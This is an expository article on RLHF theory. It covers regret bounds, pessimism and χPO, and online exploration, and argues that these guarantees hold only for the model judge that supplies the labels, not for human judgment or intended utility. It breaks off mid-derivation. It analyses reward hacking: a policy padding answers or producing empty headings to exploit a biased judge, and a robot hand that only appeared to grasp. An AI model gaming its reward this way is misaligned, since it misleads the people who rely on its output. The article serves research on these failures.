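# What RLHF regret and convergence theorems guarantee when the true reward is played by a model

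## The setting: policies, preference labels and four different rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. It follows pretraining on large amounts of text and fine-tuning on written examples. Developers use it partly because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. In the standard version, developers fit a scoring function, the reward model, to the comparisons. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

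Theorems about RLHF assume that a true reward function underlies the comparisons, and they bound how far the trained model falls short under that function. Measuring this shortfall requires a true reward that a computer can evaluate many thousands of times. Human labels are too expensive for that, so experimenters often use a second model to supply the reward, either a large reward model or a language model prompted to act as a judge. The experiment then measures the shortfall according to that model's scores, which does not by itself establish how far the trained model falls short by human judgment.

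### RLHF as a contextual bandit

Theorists usually treat RLHF as a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which a learner sees a situation, takes one action and gets feedback on that action alone. Most later work follows the setup in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023). The situation is a prompt $x$ drawn from a fixed distribution $d$, and the action is an entire response $y$. The language model is a policy $\pi$, which gives each prompt a probability distribution $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ over responses. Training starts from a policy $\pi_0$ (most papers call it the reference policy), which is usually the fine-tuned model. A response doesn't affect the next prompt, so this setup leaves out long conversations and agents that act over many steps.

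A labeller sees the prompt with two responses and marks the better one. In offline versions, the learner receives a fixed set of labelled pairs. In online versions, training runs in rounds. In each round, policies draw new responses, the labeller compares them, and the learner refits. For example, in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the current policy draws one response of each pair and the starting policy draws the other.

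To connect labels with reward, the theorems need a rule. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It posits an unknown function $r^*(x,y)$, the assumed true reward, and makes the chance of preferring one response depend on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the labeller prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The labeller has a 50% chance of preferring $y_1$ if the two rewards are equal, and about a 73% chance if the reward of $y_1$ is higher by 1. Xiong and colleagues restrict $r^*$ to values between 0 and 1, so in their setting the labeller prefers the best response to the worst at most about 73% of the time.

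The formula depends only on differences in reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no label probability, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of reward. They also note that the basic model assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. A later section covers how badly real people fit this model.

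From $n$ labelled pairs, with $y_i^+$ the preferred and $y_i^-$ the rejected response, the learner picks the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal R} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

The set $\mathcal R$ contains the candidate reward functions, in practice one for each setting of a neural network's parameters. Direct preference optimization skips fitting a reward function and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The resulting policy still implies a learned reward, which equals a constant times $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x))$, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

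What counts as a good policy? Most of the theorems use expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb E_{x\sim d,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim d}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb E$ is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x))$ over those responses; it is zero when the two policies agree. The weight $\beta > 0$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from $\pi_0$. Xiong and colleagues write this weight as $\eta$, while Wu and colleagues write it as $1/\eta$. One reason for the penalty is that maximizing reward alone produces degenerate policies. For example, Xiong and colleagues note that a policy trained only on a safety score tends to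 refuse every question.

The policy that maximizes $J$ is proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under $\pi_0$, with rewards 0.9 and 0.4. The optimal policy gives the better response 88% of the time when $\beta = 0.25$ and 62% of the time when $\beta = 1$.

The learner cannot compute $J$ because $r^*$ is unknown. The training algorithm instead maximizes the same expression with $\hat r$ in place of $r^*$, and the theorems bound the resulting loss in $J$.

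### Regret, sample complexity and convergence

Regret is the shortfall of a policy against a comparison policy. For a single output policy $\hat\pi$ it is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi) = J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi).$$

This line leaves two choices open. The comparison policy $\pi^*$ may be the best policy or any other, and $J$ may include the penalty or leave it out. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) bounds the shortfall in plain expected reward, without the penalty, against any comparison policy. The choice of $J$ changes the regret. In the two-response example with $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy has zero regret under the penalized $J$, but it picks the worse response 38% of the time, so its plain expected reward is about 0.19 lower than that of a policy that always picks the better one.

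Cumulative regret adds up the shortfalls of the policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ used over $T$ rounds of online training:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big).$$

If this sum grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. This does not guarantee a small shortfall for the last policy, which a developer would probably deploy.

Sample complexity turns the question round and asks how many labels the learner needs. For a tolerated shortfall $\varepsilon$ and a tolerated failure probability $\delta$, it is

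$$n(\varepsilon,\delta) = \min\big\{n : P\big(J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_n) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta\big\},$$

where $\hat\pi_n$ is the policy trained on $n$ labels. Wu and colleagues prove that for offline data under Bradley-Terry a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough, so halving the tolerated shortfall doubles the labels. In classical reinforcement learning, without the penalty, halving it quadruples them.

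Convergence, in the sense relevant here, means that the shortfall vanishes as training goes on:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

A proof may also show how fast the shortfall shrinks. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) show that, for a version with numerical rewards as feedback, the shortfall in round $t$ shrinks roughly as $1/t$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Summing $1/t$ over 1,000 rounds gives only about 7.5, so the cumulative regret grows with powers of the logarithm of $T$. They obtain a bound of the same order for Bradley-Terry labels.

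All four definitions contain $J$, which contains $r^*$. If another function replaces $r^*$, each quantity is defined in terms of that function instead.

### Four rewards and three gaps

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a 2026 paper on imperfect rewards, follows the usual picture in describing learned reward models as proxies for a ground-truth reward "assumed to govern human preferences". Quite different functions can serve as that ground-truth reward.

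An example prompt asks for a take-home summary of a medical consultation in which the doctor considered starting a blood thinner but decided to wait for a kidney test. Four functions could score a response.

The intended utility $u$ measures how well the summary does what people want it to do, whether or not raters can tell. Here that includes the patient taking the right drugs afterwards. The human-judgment reward $h$ is the function that best describes the preferences raters report, such as those of patients who compare two summaries without seeing the medical record. The reference reward $g$ is the model used as $r^*$ in an experiment, either a large reward model or a language-model judge. The learned reward $\hat r$ is the function that training produces from the labels.

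When people supply the labels, $h$ is the natural candidate for $r^*$, and when a model supplies them, $r^*$ is $g$ by construction. Published papers use these symbols differently. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses $r^*$ for what developers actually want, which is $u$ here. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses $g$ for human preferences and marks the AI judge's preferences with a tilde.

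Three gaps separate the four functions. The estimation gap lies between $\hat r$ and $g$, the substitution gap between $g$ and $h$, and the elicitation gap between $h$ and $u$. Once the rewards share a scale and a zero point, the gaps add up for any response:

$$u - \hat r = \underbrace{(g - \hat r)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{(h - g)}_{\text{substitution}} + \underbrace{(u - h)}_{\text{elicitation}}.$$

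The terms have signs, so they can offset one another. Invented scores for four summaries of the consultation show how the gaps work:

| Summary | $u$ | $h$ | $g$ | $\hat r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fluent, but lists the blood thinner as already started | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correct, but padded to three pages | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Neat headings with almost nothing under them | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 |

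If there is no KL penalty and training finds the summary that scores highest under $\hat r$, the result is the page of empty headings. Headings were common among the winning responses in the training data, and no labelled pair taught the reward model that they need content. More labels from $g$ would fix this, and the padded summary would win. It has zero regret under $g$, but a regret of 0.3 under $h$ and 0.2 under $u$. Closing one gap between the rewards can leave patients worse off if another stays open. For example, if human raters replaced the judge, the fluent summary with the wrong drug information would win, and utility would drop from 0.7 to 0.2.

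The estimation gap is the one RLHF theory was built to control. It exists because a finite set of labels covers only part of the space of responses. Xiong and colleagues observe that the fitted reward agrees well with $r^*$ only on certain distributions of responses, and training moves the policy away from those distributions.

Medical studies give mixed evidence on the substitution gap. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, GPT-o3-mini scored clinical summaries with a validated rating instrument and was about as reliable as expert raters, with an intraclass correlation of 0.818. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared a language-model judge with a senior ophthalmologist on answers to patients' questions about their eyes. Agreement, measured by κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.788 on accuracy but only 0.436 on completeness. The lower figure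 partly reflects how hard completeness is to judge, since the ophthalmologist and a resident reached only 0.572 on it. On accuracy, the judge agreed with the ophthalmologist more closely than the resident did.

So the gap can be small for one criterion and wide for another, on the same answers. Judges' biases can also consistently favour certain kinds of answers. Xia and colleagues cite earlier findings that language-model judges favour longer answers, answers from models similar to themselves and answers shown first. Similarly, *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), which used Mistral as the main judge of 103 summaries, reports that greater length was associated with higher perceived usefulness but not with better factual correctness. A policy trained against a judge that favours length can increase its reward by padding its answers.

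A judge's agreement with experts before training may not persist through training, either. According to *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, the validity of decisions based on a judge depends on its agreement with experts under the conditions of intended use. In RLHF, those conditions change with every policy update.

The elicitation gap is harder to measure because nobody can look up $u$. In an Australian survey, *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), 195 of 275 participants (70.9%) said they would rather receive a consultation summary written by GPT-4 than one written by a clinician. This is good evidence about $h$, but it does not settle whether the preferred summary was medically adequate. The drug error in the table is realistic. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer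 of Patients*, raters checked summaries against the calls and found that a language model had several times listed a medication as given when the referring doctor had only considered it or had it ready. They also noted many omissions of details the receiving team could have used. A reader with only the summary could hardly have caught either kind of fault.

### The mismatch that the 2022 experiment left out

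*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the best-known experiment with a model in the role of $r^*$, explicitly warns about this. The experiment used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and measured how the gold score changed during optimization against the smaller models. The difference between the small models and the gold model is the estimation gap.

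Gao and colleagues said the main limitation of their work was that their setting lacked another source of trouble, a mismatch between the ground-truth labels and "the actual human intent". Labellers may choose options that only appear to match what they want. In an example from earlier work on human feedback, a simulated robotic hand learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. In the terms used here, this mismatch is the elicitation gap. Gao and colleagues also noted that their synthetic setting might not transfer to the real world, for instance because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. That limitation concerns the substitution gap.

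Theorems and gold-model experiments thus both concern the distance between $\hat r$ and whatever serves as $r^*$. If a theorem guarantees low regret under $r^*$ and a model $g$ serves as $r^*$, what does the guarantee imply about regret under $h$ and under $u$?

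## What a regret bound proves about the assumed true reward

A regret bound limits the shortfall under $r^*$. We can check whether it limits anything else by going through one proof and noting each place where $r^*$ appears. The simplest case is offline training, with a fixed set of $n$ labelled pairs.

### Splitting regret into errors of the learned reward

Xiong and colleagues begin with an identity. Let $\hat J$ be the objective $J$ with the learned reward $\hat r$ in place of $r^*$. Then for any comparison policy $\pi^*$ and any trained policy $\hat\pi$,

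$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[r^* - \hat r]}_{\text{underrating of } \pi^*} + \underbrace{\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*]}_{\text{overrating of } \hat\pi} + \underbrace{\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimization}}.$$

Each $\mathbb E$ averages over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy in its subscript. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any function $\hat r$.

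The optimization term cannot be positive if training finds the policy that maximizes $\hat J$. Convergence theorems address whether a real training run finds it. With the KL penalty, the term then equals $-\beta\,\mathbb E[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)]$. The regret therefore comes from $\hat r$ scoring the comparison policy's responses too low or the trained policy's responses too high. If $\hat r$ is too high by the same amount for every response to a prompt, the errors cancel. This cancellation matters because comparisons between responses don't determine the absolute level of reward.

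The invented scores for summaries of a medical consultation illustrate the identity. Here the judge $g$ serves as $r^*$, there is no KL penalty, and we compare the page of empty headings, which training picked, with the padded summary. The learned reward and the judge both give the padded summary 0.9, so the underrating is 0. The learned reward gives the empty headings 0.95 and the judge gives them 0.2, so the overrating is 0.75. The optimization term is 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05. The three terms sum to 0.7, which equals the regret under $g$, 0.9 − 0.2.

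The hard term to bound is how much $\hat r$ overrates the trained policy's own responses. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difficulty to $\hat r$ and $\hat\pi$ depending on the same dataset. Standard tools can estimate the error of $\hat r$ on responses chosen without looking at the data. But training picks responses because $\hat r$ scores them highly, and some of them score highly only because of an error in $\hat r$.

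Suppose 1,000 responses all have a true reward of 0.5, and the errors of the learned reward $\hat r$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. For a response picked in advance, the expected error is zero. But the highest learned reward among the 1,000 responses is about 0.82 on average, so $\hat r$ overrates that response by about 0.32 on average.

### Pessimism and single-policy coverage

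The standard remedy is pessimism, which means scoring each response near the low end of its plausible range. Suppose that the learner can compute an uncertainty $\Gamma(x,y)$ such that, with high probability, the fitted reward is within $\Gamma(x,y)$ of $r^*(x,y)$ for every response. It then trains against the fitted reward minus $\Gamma$. This lowered reward never exceeds $r^*$, so the overrating term is at most zero. The cost appears in the other error: the lowered reward can fall short of $r^*$ by up to $2\Gamma$. Therefore

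$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\Gamma(x,y)].$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the trained policy. It contains only the uncertainty about responses that the comparison policy would give.

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) gives a concrete version for numerical rewards and a finite set of responses. The algorithm averages the observed rewards for each response and subtracts a penalty inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. With one prompt, four possible responses and a 5% failure probability, the penalty is 0.45 for a response observed 100 times and 0.045 for one observed 10,000 times. A response that never occurs in the data gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. The algorithm then reweights the starting policy by the exponential of these lowered rewards.

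Counting does not work for language models, which almost never produce the same long response twice. Xiong and colleagues instead assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. The uncertainty about a response's reward is then large if the labelled pairs provide little information about that response's combination of features. They call uncertainty estimation for general neural networks an open problem. One heuristic they describe is to train five reward models and subtract a multiple of the variance of their scores from the average score.

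How much data does a pessimistic method need? The answer usually depends on the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy:

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb E_{x\sim d,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

If a policy always gives one particular response, and the starting policy gives that response a quarter of the time, the coefficient is 4. If the starting policy gives it one time in a million, the coefficient is a million. The starting policy has a coefficient of 1.

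A guarantee with single-policy coverage depends only on the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy. The trained policy is then not much worse than any policy that the data cover well, including the starting policy. Methods without pessimism typically need data that cover every policy the learner might output, which is a far stronger requirement when the space of possible responses is so large.

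A KL penalty can reduce the number of labels needed under single-policy coverage too. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) shows that the required sample size then grows as $1/\varepsilon$ for forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the penalty.

### The theorem for χ²-preference optimization

The usual KL penalty also keeps the trained policy close to the starting policy, but too weakly to replace pessimism. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas the coverage coefficient averages the ratio itself. If the trained policy always gives a response that the starting policy gives one time in a million, the coverage coefficient is one million but the KL is only 13.8.

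Huang and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which equals the coverage coefficient up to a constant shift and scale. Their algorithm, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), replacing $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)$. It also clips extreme values. The added penalty limits how far the optimal policy can move from $\pi_0$. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio can reach about 11 with the added penalty but about 22,000 with KL alone, ignoring constants.

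The main theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for some reward $r^*$ between 0 and $R_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ is at least 1.
- Both responses in every labelled pair come from the starting policy.
- Realizability holds: the class $\Pi$ of candidate policies contains the one that is optimal for $r^*$ under the combined χ² and KL penalty.
- For every candidate policy, the rewards that the policy implies for two responses to the same prompt differ by at most $V_{\max}$.

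Under these assumptions, and with $\beta$ tuned to the comparison policy, χPO produces with probability at least $1-\delta$ a policy that satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V_{\max}\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The sign $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a numerical constant", and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. $J$ is the expected reward without the penalty used in training.

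The proof has the same structure as the value decomposition. Fitting the labels by maximum likelihood makes the learned reward accurate on pairs from the starting policy, where the root-mean-square error in reward differences, $\varepsilon_n$, is of order $V_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n}$. For any other policy $\pi$, the average error is at most of order $\sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\varepsilon_n$.

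This leaves the hard term, because the coefficient of the trained policy could be enormous. However, training has already charged the policy about $\beta C^{\hat\pi}$ through the χ² penalty, and for any value of the coefficient

$$\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}\,\varepsilon_n - \beta\, C^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{\varepsilon_n^2}{4\beta}.$$

The overrating minus the penalty therefore stays small however far the policy moves. The comparison policy adds an error of $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}\,\varepsilon_n$ and a bias of about $\beta C^{\pi^*}$, because the penalty also discourages good policies. Raising $\beta$ increases this bias but reduces overoptimization. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon_n/\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$ balances the two effects and gives the theorem.

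Solving the bound for $n$ gives a sense of scale. Take a reward range of 1, $V_{\max} = 2$, a coverage coefficient of 4, $\log(|\Pi|/\delta) = 20$ and a target error of 0.1. Ignoring the hidden constant, the learner needs

$$n \approx \frac{V_{\max}^2\, e^{4R_{\max}}\, C^{\pi^*} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{4 \times 54.6 \times 4 \times 20}{0.01} \approx 1.7 \text{ million}$$

comparisons. This is a realistic number for a large developer. According to Xiong and colleagues, the project behind Meta's LLaMA 2 models had 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected about 1.4 million more.

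If both the reward range and $V_{\max}$ double, the number of comparisons required rises to about 380 million. A range of 2 is still modest, because the labeller would prefer the best response to the worst at most 88% of the time. Tuning $\beta$ also requires the coverage coefficient, which the developer may not know. Without it, Huang and colleagues obtain a bound with the coefficient squared, which here means about 7 million comparisons.

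The value of 20 for the log-complexity is the most generous input. With a 5% failure probability, it allows about 24 million candidate policies. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the logarithm of the number of possible settings is about 11 billion, and the required sample would be near $10^{15}$. Finer measures of the size of a class could give far smaller numbers. Still, the theorem is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for deciding how much data to collect.

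### A case with four responses in which DPO fails

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between DPO and χPO with one prompt and four responses. The starting policy produces $a_0$ with probability $1/2$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and $a_3$ otherwise. The learner considers two reward functions, which both give $a_0$ a reward of 0.5 and $a_3$ a reward of 0. The true function gives $a_1$ a reward of 1 and $a_2$ a reward of 0, and the other swaps these values.

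A dataset of 1,000 labelled pairs has about a 13.5% chance of containing neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$. Both functions then fit the labels equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. No method could reliably find the best response, $a_1$, from such data. But $a_0$ has a coverage coefficient of only 2, so a good method should do about as well as always giving $a_0$.

The table works out what happens with $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$ when the learner has picked the wrong function.

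| Response | Starting policy | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4% | 99% |
| $a_1$ | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| $a_2$ | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 96% | 0.5% |
| $a_3$ | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

DPO almost always gives a worthless response that no labeller has seen. Its regret against $a_0$ is about 0.48, while χPO's is about 0.003, although both use the same wrong reward function. DPO also cuts the probability of $a_0$ from 50% to 4%, even though $a_0$ is the better of the two responses in the data. Huang and colleagues connect this with reports from several experimenters that DPO makes both preferred and rejected responses less likely.

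More data with the same gap in coverage would not help. For every $\beta$ up to $1/(2\log n)$, DPO's regret stays above a constant as $n$ grows. Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 does help in this small example, reducing DPO's regret to about 0.04. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to extend the failure to every value of $\beta$.

### Online bounds

An offline learner can compete only with policies that its data cover. An online learner can go further because it influences which responses the labeller sees, but it still has to explore deliberately. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy, can fail to explore even when there are only two possible responses. If the starting policy rarely gives the better one, online DPO may not try it until the number of rounds is exponential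 in $1/\beta$. Under their result, regret at $\beta = 0.01$ can be at least 1/8 in each of the first 134,000 rounds, with a probability that does not shrink as $\beta$ does. Values this small occur in practice. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) cite 0.01 and 0.02 as the best values for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI.

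The usual answer is optimism, the reverse of pessimism. An online learner can afford to overrate responses it knows little about. If the high estimate is right, the policy earns a high reward, and if it is wrong, the labels correct it. Exploratory preference optimization (XPO) adds one term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of the starting policy's typical responses. In each round it compares a response from the current policy with one from the starting policy. After $T$ rounds, the best policy of the run satisfies

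$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim (V_{\max}+R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

Here $J$ includes the KL penalty, and $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximizes $J$. The coefficient $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ measures how well the best data distribution would cover the candidate policies, so it can be small even when the starting policy covers them badly. With two possible responses, it is at most 2. Identifying the best policy from the run requires validation data.

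Xiong and colleagues instead explore with a second policy, chosen so that comparing its responses with the main policy's would be most informative. With $d$ reward features, the number of labels needed grows as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. The regret in this bound also includes the KL penalty.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, found that earlier analyses don't make full use of the KL penalty. They drop the optimization term from the regret decomposition because it is never positive, then bound each round's regret by a multiple of the reward error, which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt t$. Zhao and colleagues keep the KL terms and bound the regret by the squared error, which shrinks as $1/t$, so the cumulative regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

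This result is proved only for feedback in the form of noisy numerical rewards, though Zhao and colleagues say known techniques extend the analysis to comparisons. The bound is also proportional to $1/\beta$, so it weakens as the penalty gets lighter.

A bound that includes the KL penalty also limits the loss of plain reward, though less tightly. For any comparison policy $\pi$, rearranging the definition of $J$ gives

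$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r^*] - \mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r^*] \le \big(J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)\big) + \beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim d}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x))\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ maximizes $J$. If the comparison policy always gives a one-in-a-million response and $\beta = 0.01$, the last term is about 0.14. Xie and colleagues can make this term vanish by shrinking $\beta$ as $T$ grows, because their bound has no explicit factor that explodes when $\beta$ is small.

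The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ arises instead because the logistic function flattens out, so comparisons with a very weak response provide little information. Li and Yan construct an example with three responses. Suppose their rewards are 0, 8 and 10, and the starting policy gives the worthless response 99.98% of the time. The response with reward 8 loses to the worthless one in about 3 of 10,000 comparisons, and the response with reward 10 loses even fewer. These comparisons barely distinguish the two good responses, although the better one would win 88% of direct comparisons between them. XPO always takes its second response from the starting policy. Li and Yan prove that an optimistic learner that does this can, with probability at least 1/64, have a regret of at least 0.01 in every round for about 10,000 rounds.

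*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that online learning can avoid exponential dependence on the reward range, which Xie and colleagues and Huang and colleagues had both called an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. The algorithm trains in stages, and the policy from each stage becomes the opponent for the next. Its exploration bonus favours policies that might win more comparisons against this opponent, whereas earlier methods favoured high estimated rewards. The key lemma applies to responses whose reward is at most 1 higher than that of the opponent's response. For these, the shortfall in reward is at most $20R_{\max}$ times the shortfall in the probability of winning. As the opponent improves, more comparisons fall into this informative range, and the number of labels becomes polynomial in the reward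 range. An offline learner cannot use this method because it cannot choose new opponents.

Li and Yan also update the opponent by comparing each policy with the one from the previous round. Their regret includes the KL penalty and grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, with polynomial dependence on the reward range and the number of responses. The exponent is about 0.505 at $\beta = 0.02$, close to the usual 1/2, and 2/3 at $\beta = 1$. They conjecture that the exponential factors cannot be removed without a slower rate. The result applies to a finite set of responses without prompts, so it is still far from the setting of language models.

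| Result | Setting | KL penalty in the regret? | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, pessimism | offline | yes | uncertainty about the comparison policy's responses |
| *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* | offline | yes, forward KL | labels grow as $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Huang and colleagues, χPO | offline | no | labels grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, exponential in reward range |
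| Xiong and colleagues, exploration | online | yes | labels grow as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Xie and colleagues, XPO | online | yes | labels grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, exponential in reward range |
| Zhao and colleagues | online, numerical rewards | yes | regret grows as $\log T$ |
| Chen and colleagues | online | no | labels polynomial in reward range |
| Li and Yan | online, no prompts | yes | regret grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, polynomial in reward range |

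### Where the assumed true reward enters

In the χPO proof, $r^*$ generates the labels, which is why maximum likelihood recovers differences in $r^*$. It also defines $J$, the measure used in the final result. The steps in between convert an error on one distribution of responses into an error on another and balance it against a penalty. These steps don't depend on who or what produced the labels. The online proofs for preference labels use $r^*$ in the same two ways.

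The theorem therefore holds for any source of labels that meets its assumptions. If a model $g$ supplies them, the theorem applies with $g$ in place of $r^*$ throughout, and it bounds

$$J_g(\pi^*) - J_g(\hat\pi),$$

where $J_g$ is the expected reward under $g$. This is a fidelity guarantee, a bound on performance under the reference reward only. Human judgment does not appear in it. Xie and colleagues make the generality explicit: in their setup the annotator may be a human or an AI, such as a larger language model, and the same Bradley-Terry assumption covers both.

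Labels from a model can satisfy that assumption better than labels from people. An experimenter can compute $g$ for two responses and draw the label at random with exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, but nobody can make human raters label this way. The guarantee can therefore be better justified for a synthetic $g$ than for $h$, although people care more about $h$.

Some common ways of labelling with a model break the assumption. One is to have the model always pick the higher-scoring response, because a Bradley-Terry labeller with a reward range of 1 would pick that response at most about 73% of the time. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first also breaks it, because a reward function of prompt and response cannot express a preference that depends on order.

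Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, the offline guarantee can fail. Huang and colleagues also study general preferences, which may be cyclic, with $a$ beating $b$, $b$ beating $c$ and $c$ beating $a$. The goal is then a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any rival policy. They construct two problems that differ only in the labeller's preferences. In both, the starting policy has good coverage of a policy that meets this goal. Yet for any algorithm and any number of labels, the expected error is at least 1/8 on at least one of the two problems, where zero error means the policy meets the goal.

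In an experiment, different functions can fill the two roles of $r^*$. Xiong and colleagues used UltraRM-13B, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, both to label the pairs and to serve as the ground truth for evaluation. This matches the theorems, with $g$ as $r^*$. Huang and colleagues used a dataset of human comparisons to train a small language model to summarize posts, and GPT-4o judged the results. Because the labels and the judgments came from different sources, the theorem does not directly bound what the experiment measured. The results still fit the theory. With $\beta = 0.05$ and four passes through the data, χPO won 48% of comparisons with a baseline and DPO won 38%. With $\beta = 0.005$, χPO won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%.

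Huang and colleagues describe χPO as "provably robust to overoptimization". They introduce overoptimization as a decline in the model's true quality, which a reader may take to mean quality by human standards. The formal result covers only robustness to estimation error: errors of $\hat r$ in regions with few labels will not ruin performance under the function that produced the labels. In the consultation example with labels from the judge, pessimism would guard against the page of empty headings, which won only because $\hat r$ scored it too high, but not against the padded summary, which the judge itself scores highest. Ruling out the padded summary requires a separate bound on how far $g$ and $h$ can differ.

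## What a convergence theorem says training converges to

A regret bound limits a policy's shortfall after a given amount of data. A convergence theorem describes where training ends up if it goes on long enough. Papers on RLHF use the word "convergence" for three different claims, and in each of them some function determines the end point:

| Claim | What increases | Limit | What determines the limit |
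|---|---|---|---|
| The optimizer converges | training steps | the best policy for a fixed reward | the reward used in training |
| The policy generalizes | training data | the best policy across all prompts | the reward behind the data |
| Self-play converges | rounds of play | an equilibrium that no rival policy beats | the preference model that picks the winners |

### The limit policy for a fixed reward

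Take one prompt and any reward function $r$, and let $J_r$ be the penalized objective with $r$ as the reward. The derivation in *EXACT* (2026) treats the probability of each response as a free variable and adds a multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y\mid x)$ to zero gives

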